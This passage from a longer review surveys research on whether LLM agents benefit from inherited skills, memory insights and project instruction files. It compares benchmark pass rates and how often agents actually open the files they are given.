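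It is harder to tell where the insights came from, because GPT-4 wrote them for a weaker model. When GPT-3.5 wrote them instead, HotPotQA success was 32%, the same as with insights written by a person. So 7 of the 11 points that ExpeL gained over the baseline depended on the stronger writer. But GPT-4's general knowledge doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because insights drawn only from the fixed examples in the prompt, without any training attempts, gave no advantage over the baseline. Adding Reflexion's reflections to the material for the insights lowered success to 29%. Zhao, Huang and colleagues suspected that some reflections contained invented details.

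ExpeL also tested whether insights from HotPotQA would help on FEVER, in which the agent checks factual claims against Wikipedia. GPT-4 rewrote the insights as a paragraph of advice, and the prompt told the agent it must follow the advice closely. Success rose from 63% to 70%. When GPT-4 rewrote the insights without seeing any FEVER examples, success reached only 65%. Most of the gain appeared only when GPT-4 could study examples of the new task, and the experiment did not test whether it might have written equally good advice from those examples alone.

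Zhao, Wang and colleagues later altered the stored experience of ExpeL and similar agents. They found that the agents consistently depended on raw experience but often disregarded or misread condensed experience, such as ExpeL's insights.

### Counting how often agents reuse their libraries

A library should be most useful if the agent uses the same entry many times. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether this happened in two mathematics systems with reported gains in accuracy.

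The first, LEGO-Prover, writes formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. It had stored more than 20,000 lemmas, small proved results that could be used in later proofs. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues searched the published logs of successful attempts and found that only 1,233 lemmas had ever appeared in the prompt. Only one appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. When they searched for lemma names alone, to allow for edited versions, they found six reused lemmas.

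The second system, TroVE, answers competition mathematics questions by writing Python programs. It generates 15 programs per question and takes the most common answer. It writes five of the programs without the library, five while trying to add a function to it, and five while trying to use a stored function. After 3,201 questions, the libraries contained 15 functions. Correct solutions had reused two of them, a test for perfect squares and a test for prime numbers, three times in total.

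The systems might still have benefited indirectly, by treating stored entries as examples. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore prevented reuse. They gave LEGO-Prover a separate library for each problem, and it solved one fewer of 12 problems in each of two runs. They stopped TroVE from seeing its library but let it keep all 15 programs per question. TroVE's accuracy rose in three of four subjects, including from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory, and fell slightly in geometry. They suggested that the original gains came from correcting failed attempts and taking a majority vote.

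Two studies in 2025 found a simpler explanation. In the original comparison, TroVE reached 20% accuracy, against 12% for the same model without a library. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025) let the model without a library generate 15 programs per question, as TroVE did, and its accuracy rose to 24%. Correcting an error in how TroVE chose among its answers brought TroVE to 25%, which was not significantly higher. The original comparison had therefore mostly measured the value of extra attempts.

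LEGO-Prover's advantage disappeared in the same way. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) ran it with GPT-4o on a fifth of the test problems. With equal numbers of attempts, it solved 29.3%, compared with 23.1% for a simpler method without a library. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much, and with equal spending the figures were 23.8% and 23.1%. The study also measured partial copying and found that the model adapted lemmas from its prompt, but usually used each one for only one problem.

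Libraries may still be useful despite these results. Competition problems vary widely, and standard Python packages already contain many of the functions these problems share, so there may have been little worth storing. Minecraft tasks have many more steps in common, since the agent must collect wood, stone or metal before it can make most tools. Voyager's faster progress in a new world is consistent with reuse of stored programs, but Wang and colleagues didn't count how often new programs called old ones.

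### Missing controls

None of the three original experiments had a true placebo. Reflexion could have included a reflection from an unrelated task, to test whether the specific lesson mattered or whether any suggestion to change approach would have been enough. Voyager could have included a library of unrelated functions, to separate the effect of useful procedures from the effect of seeing valid code. ExpeL came closest with its random records, but it had no similar control for its insights.

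The experiments also had too few repeats. With three runs per arm, even three successes against none would occur by chance one time in ten. ExpeL reported small standard errors, such as 1.7 points for its 39% success rate on HotPotQA, but they reflected only the variation between splits of the same 100 questions. Drawing a new set of 100 questions would by itself give a standard error of nearly 5 points.

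The papers offered little evidence that the agents had used what they loaded. Wang and colleagues reported that the right skill was among the five retrieved in 96.5% of searches, but retrieving a skill does not mean GPT-4 used it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues picked out individual successful runs and named an insight that might have influenced each one. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues searched the solutions for stored text, which is a simple check for code and formal proofs. It works less well for written advice, which an agent can follow without repeating its words. To test whether an agent uses advice, researchers have to change the advice and see whether the agent's behavior changes with it.

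## How much loaded files change task success

In 2026, several groups compared runs with and without files, using newer models, more configurations and harder tasks than the first experiments. The average change in success rate ranged from a gain of 64 percentage points to a small loss. Much of that variation seems to come from how the researchers chose the tasks and whether the files contained information the model lacked.

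### Skills written by experts

The 87 tasks in *SkillsBench* span eight fields and include estimating flood risk and analyzing a hedge fund's holdings. Each task comes with skills that people wrote. *SkillsBench* ran every task three times with the skills and three times without them in each of 18 combinations of model and harness, for a total of 9,396 runs. Agents usually opened the skills when they had them, though the task instructions never told them to. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 points.

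All 18 combinations improved. GLM 5.1 gained the most, rising from 32.7% to 58.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained the least, from 16.0% to 20.1%. Both ran in OpenHands.

Gains in points are hard to compare between agents that start at different levels, because an agent that already passes half the tasks has less room to improve. Normalized gain divides the improvement by the room that was left:

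g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

GPT-5.5 in OpenHands rose from 51.5% to 67.3%, a gain of 15.8 out of a possible 48.5 points, so its g is 33%. MiniMax M2.7 gained slightly more, 16.8 points, but out of a possible 81.9, so its g is about 21%. The average g over all 18 combinations is 25.5%.

| Field | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
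| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | +28.8 pp |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | +24.1 pp |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | +18.9 pp |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | +15.7 pp |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | +14.2 pp |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | +12.6 pp |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | +11.6 pp |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | +9.7 pp |

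The largest gains came on tasks that depend on a specialized procedure. For the flood-risk task, the skill included the probability distribution that US government hydrologists use and the function calls for fitting it. Without the skill, agents improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time, compared with 68.5% with it.

A few tasks like this one raise the average a lot. The ten tasks with the biggest gains improved by 67 points on average and account for almost half of the total gain across all 87. Thirteen tasks got worse, but the largest drop was 7.4 points, or four fewer passes in 54 runs, which could easily be chance. The team read logs from these thirteen tasks and blamed skills that prescribed heavy or brittle procedures. That may be right, but the drops are too small to confirm it.

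Longer instructions seemed to help less. Tasks whose skills had short instructions gained 19.0 points and those with medium-length instructions gained 21.5, while the five tasks with the longest instructions gained 0.7. But each group contains different tasks, and harder tasks may need longer instructions.

The 16.6-point average gain was measured under favorable conditions. Reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and tasks where the skills made no measurable difference. The team also chose skills from the top quarter of its quality ratings. The benchmark has no placebo arm, so some of the gain could come from the extra text alone. That is unlikely to explain the largest gains, however, because irrelevant skills lowered success in Sha and colleagues' experiment.

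### Skills that agents wrote before starting

On the same benchmark, skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered the pass rate by 8.1 points in Claude Code, 11.3 in Codex and 11.5 in Gemini CLI. The agent writing the skills could inspect the task and its files but had instructions not to solve the task.

To learn why these skills failed, the team read a small number of logs from tasks with extreme results. In 10 of the 12 logs from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent showed no sign of having noticed the files. An unopened file can't help, but it shouldn't do much harm either, so this explains the lack of a gain better than it explains the loss. Missing runs could account for at most 1 point of the loss in Claude Code and Codex, and at most 3 points in Gemini CLI.

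In Claude Code, the agent wrote its skill file and solved the task in the same trial, and the writing sometimes displaced work on the task. On a task that involved converting a 3D model to another format, the log ended while the agent was still saving its skill. A successor that inherited a finished file wouldn't have this problem.

Some agents did open the files, but the files contained mistakes. In one task, agents had to calculate the mass of a scanned object. The self-written skill included a "critical gotcha" that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres, along with a script to convert them. Both agents ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill for this task included a warning against assuming millimetres. The maintainers later changed the test to also accept the answer based on millimetres, so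 the task may have been ambiguous.

The clearest success came mostly from details of one specific task rather than reusable knowledge. The agent that wrote the skill had inspected the web page its successor would have to repair, and it listed the faulty components and every identifier the test would check. The successor passed every time with this skill, while agents with the human-written skill always failed.

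Because the team chose extreme cases, the logs don't show how much each of these problems contributed to the average loss.

### Public skills for programming

Han and colleagues found that their 98 public programming skills had almost no effect on average. Agents passed an average of 76.6% of checks without the skill and 76.9% with it. The change was less than 1 percentage point in each of the four combinations of model and harness.

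Of the six skills with a statistically significant effect, four helped and two did harm. Some of the other 92 could still have a modest effect that ten tasks per skill were too few to detect.

The Viper skill had the largest gain, 17.7 points. Its tasks required a program to combine settings from several sources in a fixed order, with explicit overrides taking priority over environment variables, and environment variables over files. When agents without the skill wrote their own code for this, it often passed their own tests but failed the benchmark's tests of priority and data types. On one task, the share of checks passed rose from 26.7% to 93.3% when the skill led the agent to use the Viper library.

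The largest loss came from a skill for asyncio, Python's library for running many operations at once. The average fell 17.0 points, from 83.2% to 66.2%, with losses of 16 to 19 points in all four combinations. Han and colleagues attribute this to broad guidance that matched the tasks poorly, but the harmful run they examine in detail involved a different skill.

That skill contains templates for automated workflows on GitHub. The task asked for four files in a folder named "ci", but the skill's template for this kind of file used ".github/workflows". Claude Haiku 4.5 put its files under the template's folder, and 14 of the 16 checks failed because the files weren't in the required location. Without the skill, it had passed all 16. Similar mistakes may explain other large losses. In 118 pairs, the score fell by at least 50 points with the skill, and in 39 of these, the required output was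 missing or in the wrong place, according to the tests.

### Project instructions that agents follow

An agent could follow a file closely and still solve no more tasks than it would without one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this pattern with project instruction files. The study tested four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from well-known Python projects, and on CTXBench, a new set of 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had already written instruction files. Each agent attempted every task once without a file and once with a file that a model had written using the harness's setup command. On CTXBench, the agents also attempted each task with the developers' file.

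| Tasks | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 48.8% | 48.3% | – |
| CTXBench | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

These are averages over the four agents. No difference from the no-file runs was statistically significant. The developers' files came closest to significance, with a gain of 2.4 points (p = 0.21), but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a small loss to a gain of about 6 points. Developers' files did significantly better than model-written ones, by about 4 percentage points. The 7% that Gloaguen and colleagues give for this difference is a relative figure.

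Gloaguen and colleagues originally wrote in their abstract that the files "generally reduce task success rates". In the revised paper, they conclude that the files make no significant difference.

The files did change how the agents worked. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when none did. Agents with files also ran more tests, searched more of the code and took more steps. Model-written files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

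Extra testing and searching don't help if the agent was already going to find the right fix. Most model-written files described the project's layout, but agents with these files didn't reach the relevant code any sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, although the text was already in its context.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the files repeated what agents could read elsewhere in the project. To test this, they generated the files and then deleted the project's other documentation before the agent started. Without that documentation, model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. This suggests that the kind of file that may be redundant in a well-documented project can still be useful in a poorly documented one.

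### Files written from experience

None of these files recorded what an earlier run had learned by trying a task, so the results don't directly measure inheritance. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so. It used 20 tasks, 17 of them adapted from SkillsBench, with 100 variants in all. Six models each wrote skills, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted every variant with each set. The table shows averages over the six writers.

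| Skill supplied | Variants passed |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2% |
| Written in one pass | 30.4% |
| Revised after the writer's own attempt | 31.1% |
| Revised with a teacher's answers | 27.5% |
| Written with Anthropic's skill-creator procedure | 27.3% |
| Written by people | 74.5% |

Every method helped, but having the writer try the task, review the log and revise its skill added only 0.6 points over writing the skill in a single pass. In a longer test on office tasks, accuracy rose after the first revision, then fell sharply as the writer kept revising from its own attempts. When the writer could question a teacher after each failure, accuracy rose steadily through four rounds. But the teacher had access to the human-written skill, so the improvement may have come from that skill rather than from experience.

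The gap between no skill and human-written skills partly results from how Zhong and colleagues chose their tasks. They kept a task only if an agent without a skill passed each variant at most half the time, and an agent with the human-written skill passed it at least once. The low starting pass rate may also explain why skills written in one pass raised the rate by 20 points on these tasks but lowered it by 8 to 11 on SkillsBench. Agents there passed 36% to 47% of tasks without help, so a bad skill could turn more successes into failures. This effect is visible in only one category, file management and command-line work, where agents passed 16.7% of variants without a skill, 4.2% to 15.3% with model-written skills, and 65.0% with human-written ones.

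In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested inherited skills on tasks that weren't in the earlier runs. They split five benchmarks in half. Six models each attempted one half, and five models used the logs, including those of failed attempts, to write a skill for each benchmark. The model that had produced the logs then attempted the other half three times with the skill in its standing instructions.

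About three quarters of the 150 combinations of benchmark, skill-writing model and skill-using model improved, and the rest got worse. The average gain was 2.3 points overall, ranging by benchmark from 0.5 points on the household tasks of ALFWorld to 3.6 on spreadsheet tasks. On the spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4 had the largest single gain, 14.7 points, using a skill written by the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

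In 25 of the 150 combinations, the same model made the attempts, wrote the skill and used it. These combinations are the closest match to a lineage in which every run has the same weights. They gained 2.4 points on average, but five got worse.

Skills distilled only from failed attempts did worst, so a lineage that never succeeds may have little worth passing on. Models were also poor at recognizing useful skills. When GPT-5.4 read pairs of skills and predicted which would help more, it was right 46% of the time, and only 16% of the time when their effects differed by at least 5 points. This suggests that it preferred polished general advice to the specific warnings that helped. An agent that chooses which files to keep by reading them could discard the better ones.

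Gains are much larger when the successor gets a task that an earlier run has already solved. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) had a strong model attempt each task. They compiled skills from the attempts with verified results and gave those skills to three weaker models facing the same tasks. Pass rates rose by 4.5 to 18.8 points, mostly on tasks the strong model had solved. The researchers work for Zep, which sells the service that compiled the skills. Their main tests don't cover new tasks, so part of the gain may come from passing on solutions to those tasks rather than more general methods.

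Agents did better with human-written files than with model-written ones in most of these comparisons. The main exception is Tao and colleagues' experiment, where agents did better with skills refined from records of attempts than with human-written ones. Test results guided those refinements, while Zhong and colleagues' writers had to judge their revisions themselves.

Experiments that give agents carefully written histories could also overestimate how well agents cope with the experience they really inherit. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes agents whose earlier experience was out of date because something they relied on had since changed. They succeeded 46% of the time after doing the earlier task themselves, but 88% of the time when they instead received a hand-written history of that task in which the agent checked that its change had been saved. The agents copied the check, verifying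 their first change in 84% of runs with this history but in only 30% after their own earlier task. When the researchers removed the check from the hand-written history, success fell to 58%.

### Why the results disagree

The table below compares the main results. Normalized gain is based on average pass rates, except in Han and colleagues' experiment, where it is based on the share of checks passed.

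| Experiment | How the text was loaded | Without | With | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, human-written skills | Agent's choice | 10.2% | 74.5% | 72% |
| *SkillsBench*, human-written skills | Agent's choice | 33.9% | 50.5% | 25% |
| Zhong and colleagues, skills revised after an attempt | Agent's choice | 10.2% | 31.1% | 23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | Automatic | 59.6% | 62.0% | 6% |
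| Huang and colleagues, skills from earlier attempts | Automatic | 46.6% | 48.9% | 4% |
| Han and colleagues, public skills | Automatic | 76.6% | 76.9% | 1% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, model-written files on CTXBench | Automatic | 59.6% | 57.8% | −5% |

The same two models gained much more on SkillsBench than in Han and colleagues' experiment, so the choice of models doesn't explain the gap between the results. On SkillsBench, using OpenHands, GPT-5.4 mini gained 11.5 points and Kimi K2.6 gained 20.6. In Han and colleagues' experiment, which used Codex and Claude Code, the averages for these models changed by between −0.3 and +0.8 points. Subject matter explains only part of the gap, since scores on the software tasks in SkillsBench still rose by 11.6 points.

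Strong baselines leave less room for improvement, but they can't fully explain the small gains either. If the public skills had achieved the same normalized gain as those in SkillsBench, Han and colleagues' average would have risen by about 6 points. Of the 92 skills with no detectable effect, 35 had tasks on which agents passed less than 80% of checks without the skill, and 20 of these 35 raised or lowered the average by less than 2 points. On SWE-bench Lite, agents without a file failed about half the tasks, and model-written files still didn't help.

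The largest gains are in experiments where the agent chose whether to open the file, and the smallest are in those where the harness or prompt supplied it automatically, so unopened files do not seem to explain the smaller gains. Automatic loading could even do harm by exposing an agent to a poorly matched file that it would otherwise have left closed. None of these experiments measured that effect, because none compared the two ways of loading with the same files and tasks.

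The way researchers selected or wrote the tasks probably matters more. SkillsBench and Han and colleagues both matched tasks to skills, but SkillsBench reviewers wanted tasks that were much easier with the skill. Han and colleagues told the model that wrote their tasks to make every description complete enough for an agent to do the work "without hidden knowledge". This makes the tasks fairer to agents without the skill, but removes much of the need for the skill. Ordinary work presumably includes both kinds of task, in proportions that neither benchmark measures.

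The files also differ in how much they add to what the model already knows. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*. They gave six models expert skills from three benchmarks, including SkillsBench, and asked each model to find problems and improve the text. Each model did this 30 times without seeing a task or a result, then worked with its own rewritten skills. On SkillsBench, the average pass rate was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite and 14.6 points lower after 30. On a set of logic questions, accuracy fell from 86.2% with the original skill to 71.4% after 30 rewrites, about the same as with no skill.

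To find out what the rewrites had lost, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. They divided the expert's text into items, such as steps, rules and code blocks, and had a model judge which of them appeared in the self-written skills. After 30 rewrites, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten had survived, compared with 23.1% of the items that appeared in none, so the models had dropped most of what only the expert had supplied.

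When Guo and colleagues then restored lost items on SkillsBench, the ones that the model would not have written recovered most of the lost pass rate, about twice as much as the others. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between benchmarks, because the tasks, models and starting text stayed the same. It also fits the finding that model-written project files helped once other documentation was gone, and Sha and colleagues' finding that models could follow invented rules only if a skill stated them.

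The agent didn't get the full benefit of a skill even when the skill was intact. When Guo and colleagues marked the unfamiliar items in the original text and asked the agent to carry them into its plan, the average pass rate on SkillsBench rose by another 4.8 points, although the skill contained no new information. Rewriting is a more serious problem for a lineage, because an agent that tidies its inherited files without testing the result tends to delete the parts that its successors couldn't work out for themselves.

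## How often agents open the files they are given

A successor may never read an inherited skill's instructions, because harnesses usually let the model decide whether to open them. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) explains this arrangement, known as staged loading. The model starts with only each skill's name and description, which take up about 100 tokens per skill. It reads the body of SKILL.md if it judges that the task matches the description, and it reads further reference documents only if the body points to them and the task needs them. A user can also call a skill by name, which loads it every time, whereas the model's own choice can vary from run to run.

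In *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026), staged loading cut token use by up to 81.7% compared with loading every skill's body at once, and the saving grew with the size of the library. Agents also picked the right skill at least as well, on average, in all but one setup. The harness needed an extra model call to choose the skills, which raised the response time from 1.75 to 2.01 seconds in one test with a small model.

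If the successor never opens a skill, only the skill's name and description can affect its behavior. The format limits the name to 64 characters and the description to 1,024, according to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), and many skill authors write much less. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of public GitHub repositories in which 26.4% of the sampled skills had no description to guide the choice. It also cites a benchmark of 80,000 skills on which search programs were 37 to 44 percentage points less accurate when they couldn't see the body of each skill.

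### Choosing from 34,000 skills

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* compared several ways of loading skills. The researchers collected 34,198 openly licensed skills from GitHub and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times in each of six conditions.

In the most favorable condition, the researchers installed the skills that people had written for the task and told the agent to load them all. In the second, they let the agent choose which to load, and in the third, they also added distracting skills to make five in total. In the last two, the agent had to search the whole collection for five skills, first with the task's own skills included and then without them. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

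| Condition | Pass rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Task's own skills, told to load all | 55.4% | – |
| Task's own skills, free to choose | 51.2% | −4.2 pp |
| Task's own skills plus distractors | 43.5% | −7.7 pp |
| Search, task's own skills in the collection | 40.1% | −3.4 pp |
| Search, task's own skills removed | 38.4% | −1.7 pp |
| No skills | 35.4% | −3.0 pp |

The skills raised Claude's score by 20 points when it had to load them. That gain was about a fifth smaller when Claude could choose whether to load them, and about 60% smaller once there were distractors. With 252 runs per condition, chance could easily produce any one of the smaller drops between conditions.

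In the logs, Claude often left skills unopened, which helps explain the decline. When it could choose, it opened at least one skill in 62% of runs and all of the task's own skills in 49%. With distractors, it opened all of the task's own skills in only 31%. When it had to search, it opened a skill in 44% of runs, or 16% if the task's own skills weren't in the collection.

Claude could not choose some skills because the search did not return them. The best search method put 65.5% of the tasks' own skills among the top five results, while a single search using the task description found only 47.0%.

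Leaving a skill closed can also be the right decision. When the tasks' own skills were removed, Kimi K2.5 opened one of the remaining skills in 38% of runs and Qwen3.5 did so in 55%, and both scored slightly lower than they did with no skills at all. Claude opened skills far less often and scored 3 points higher than it did with none.

The three models also responded differently to the instruction to load everything. Qwen3.5 passed 41.2% of runs with the instruction and 31.6% without it, a drop of almost half the benefit it got from skills. When distractors were then added, its pass rate rose to 33.7%, which is probably noise. Kimi opened a skill in 86% of runs when it could choose, and it passed about as often without the instruction (38.9%) as with it (38.5%).

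The researchers conclude from Kimi's result that an agent must both load a skill and use its content well. That may be true, but Kimi already opened skills in most runs, so the instruction could not have helped much.

A second experiment gives better evidence that opening a skill is not enough. Claude searched for five skills, tried the task with them, and wrote new skills based on what it learned. It had no access to the task's tests. A later run repeated the task with the new skills.

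With Claude, rewriting a collection that included the task's own skills raised the share of runs that opened a skill from 44% to 72%, and the pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2%. When the original collection lacked those skills, the share rose from 16% to 61%, but the pass rate barely changed (38.4% before and 37.9% after). Claude had learned to write skills that its successor would open, but in the second case they apparently contained little that helped. With Kimi, rewriting raised the opening rate from 70% to 95%, while the pass rate fell from 33.5% to 26.7%.

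### Counting one skill or all of them

*SkillsBench* concludes instead that discovery is "usually not the bottleneck". Across its 18 combinations of model and harness, agents given human-written skills opened at least one of them in 3,410 of 4,695 runs (73%). The rate ranged from 46% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands to 99% for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

The table shows five of the combinations. The pass rates for runs that opened no skill follow from the published totals.

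| Model and harness | Runs that opened a skill | Pass rate, skill opened | Pass rate, none opened | Pass rate, none installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 90% | 63% | 40% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 74% | 55% | 48% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 68% | 64% | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenHands | 54% | 69% | 34% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 46% | 30% | 12% | 16% |

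How often an agent opens its skills can depend heavily on the harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened skills in 90% of runs in Gemini CLI but only 54% in OpenHands. The reasons for leaving skills closed also seem to differ. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 passed 55% of the runs in which it opened no skills, compared with 43% when none were installed. It probably skipped skills mostly on tasks it could already do, although the skill descriptions alone may have helped. In OpenHands, Gemini did no better when it left skills closed than when it had none, so it may have missed many that it needed.

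The measurements in the two studies are closer than their conclusions suggest. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 opened at least one skill in 62% of runs in the first study, and Opus 4.7 did so in 68% of runs on SkillsBench. The lower figure, 49%, comes from a stricter test that required the agent to open every skill supplied for the task. On SkillsBench, 64 of the 87 tasks come with two or more skills, and a run that opens only one of three skills still counts as having opened a skill.

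The stricter measure counts a run as incomplete even if the agent skipped a skill it didn't need, while the looser one misses cases in which a skipped skill mattered. In one such case, Claude had to write code that splits a neural network across several processes. It found two relevant skills and opened only one, which explained how to divide the network's weights but not how to pass training signals between processes. The code failed when it used more than one process. After Claude combined material from both skills into a new one, a later run passed.

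The number of competing skills also differs. SkillsBench installs only the skills written for the task, so the agent has few wrong skills to choose from. In *More Skills, Worse Agents?* (2026), Song and Wei found that performance fell by up to 21% when they expanded a small set of helpful skills to a library of 202. They attribute the loss partly to "skill shadowing", in which the agent more often picks the wrong skill, and partly to the larger context.

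When few skills compete, unopened files seem to lower the pass rate by only a few points. Across all 18 SkillsBench combinations, agents passed about 55% of the runs in which they opened a skill and 38% of those in which they didn't. If they had done as well in the runs without an opened skill as in the others, the overall pass rate would have risen by about 5 points. Claude gained a similar amount, 4.2 points, when the researchers told it to load everything. About two thirds of the failures on SkillsBench came in runs where the agent had opened a skill. As a lineage keeps adding files, its conditions will gradually become more like those of the larger libraries, where choosing is harder.

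*Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) suggests that agents overlook skills they can see because each skill description is effectively another instruction to remember while they work on the task. Agents in the study chose skills more reliably when choosing was their only job, even when they could see the whole library.

Asking agents for a plan first didn't always get them to open the relevant skills. On a task about adaptive cruise control, GLM-5 listed three skills to load, loaded only the first, and failed. On a data visualization task, MiniMax M2.5 wrote a detailed plan that left out the relevant skill, never opened it, and also failed. The unopened skills may not have caused the first failure, because agents on SkillsBench did slightly worse on the cruise control task with skills than without them.

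### Small libraries of inherited skills

*Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* studies something closer to inheritance, because a model wrote the skills from logs of earlier runs and then used them on new tasks in later runs. GPT-5.4 both wrote and used the skills, in GitHub Copilot. The tasks came from two benchmarks. ThinkingBox-Bench has customer and staff support requests, such as changing a hotel booking, and APEX-Agents has assignments in investment banking, law and management consulting.

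Each run had either one workflow skill, which set out steps for the whole field, or two or three "ontology" skills. Each ontology skill described the records, rules and permitted changes for one group of tasks. The researchers never put a skill's text in the prompt, and they counted a skill as read only when Copilot opened its file. They audited 29,820 runs on 994 tasks.

With so few skills to choose from, agents opened them often but not always. On bank IT support, consulting helpdesk and car insurance tasks, they read the workflow skill in all five repetitions of every task. In investment banking and law, they did so on only 28% to 47% of tasks. Agents often read none of the ontology skills on bank IT tasks, and in car insurance, retail and hotel booking they frequently read only the ontology skill for another group of tasks.

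About 89% of the failures (16,060 of 18,056) came after the agent had read the skill meant for the task. That figure alone doesn't show that the skills were useless. In car insurance, for example, agents read the workflow skill in every run, so every failure followed a read. A more informative measure is the average pass rate, which the workflow skill raised by only 1.0 to 3.8 points, depending on which logs the skill came from, even though agents read it in nearly every ThinkingBox-Bench run.

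On the law tasks, with the same model and harness, agents read an ontology skill in every run but read the workflow skill in only about 71% of the runs that failed. The ontology skills changed the pass rate by +1.3 to +2.1 points and the workflow skills by −0.6 to +1.4, and none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. More consistent reading therefore brought little visible gain, although the skills also differed in content.

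The difference was larger on one task about the rules for sending advertising faxes. Agents with the workflow skill opened it in 7 of 15 runs and passed 3, while those with the ontology skills opened one in all 15 and passed 9. In many of the failed runs, the agent applied an exemption correctly but missed a separate rule about the fax's header and date. The researchers picked this task because its results differed sharply, so it doesn't show how often such large differences occur.

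### Repeating the same decision

An agent may open a skill in one run but not in the next, even when nothing has changed. Lee and colleagues designed *Skill Roulette* to measure this variation and have published their plan, but no results yet.

The plan calls for 20,400 trials with two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in each of four harnesses. Each trial starts with a fresh copy of a small web server and normally offers the agent four skills, one of which fits the task. For example, when the task is to make the server read the headers of incoming requests, the matching skill is named "Request header reading". A trial counts as an invocation if a tool call returns any part of the skill's SKILL.md to the agent or to a helper agent it started. A call that returns an error doesn't count.

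Lee and colleagues first need tasks on which the right choice is obvious. They will accept a task and its skill only if Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code opens the skill in 60 trials out of 60. If the true rate were 95%, a perfect series would occur with probability

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

If agents opened the files they were given 95% of the time, the chance of 60 trials without a miss would be about 4.6%. Because this is below 5%, 60 such trials support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 95%. The minimum number of trials is ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4, which the researchers round up to 60. If a task fails, they can revise it and try again, but they will report the failed attempts too.

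Such a strict standard makes sense because small failure rates add up when a job needs several skills. If an agent opens each of four skills with probability 0.6, and the decisions are independent, the chance that it opens all four is

0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13

Even at 95% per skill, the agent would open all four only 81% of the time.

But an agent's decisions to open different skills probably aren't independent. Claude Opus 4.6 opened at least one skill in 62% of runs and all of them in 49%. If a task had two skills and the decisions were independent, a 62% chance of opening at least one would imply only a 15% chance of opening both. Some tasks had just one skill, but that can't account for the whole difference. An agent that opens one of a task's skills seems likely to open the others, so 13% may be too low for skills that belong together.

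The main trials will change one part of the setup at a time. Lee and colleagues will vary how detailed the skill's name and description are, add near-duplicate skills, and expand the library to as many as 140 skills. They will also test instructions that discourage or demand using skills, different task wordings, and a prompt that combines all four tasks. Most conditions have only ten trials per task for each combination of model and harness. At that size, two conditions must differ by at least 40 percentage points to count as significantly different, so the study could miss moderate effects.

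In one experiment, Lee and colleagues will test whether an agent is more likely to do what a skill describes when the skill is available, even if the task doesn't ask for it. The agent will get the header task with either no skills or a single skill for running tests or updating code comments. The researchers will count the extra action whether or not the agent opens the skill file.

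## Whether the content of the notes matters

An agent can have a file's full text in its context and still act as if the file weren't there. Logs record the text the model received but not how the model used it, so researchers change the text and check whether the agent's behavior changes.

Content dependence is the degree to which the probabilities of the agent's actions change when an altered text, m′, replaces the text it loaded, m. Most experiments measure it indirectly, through the success rate S:

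loss of success = S(m) − S(m′)

If this difference is larger than noise would produce, the agent's behavior depended on the content of the notes. A difference of zero is harder to interpret, because rescued and broken tasks can cancel out.

In a 2026 paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, Zhao and colleagues measured content dependence this way for four memory systems. They call content dependence "experience faithfulness".

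### Four systems and nine sets of tasks

| Memory system | What the successor receives | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Records of successful attempts and a list of insights | HotpotQA questions, ALFWorld household tasks, WebShop purchases |
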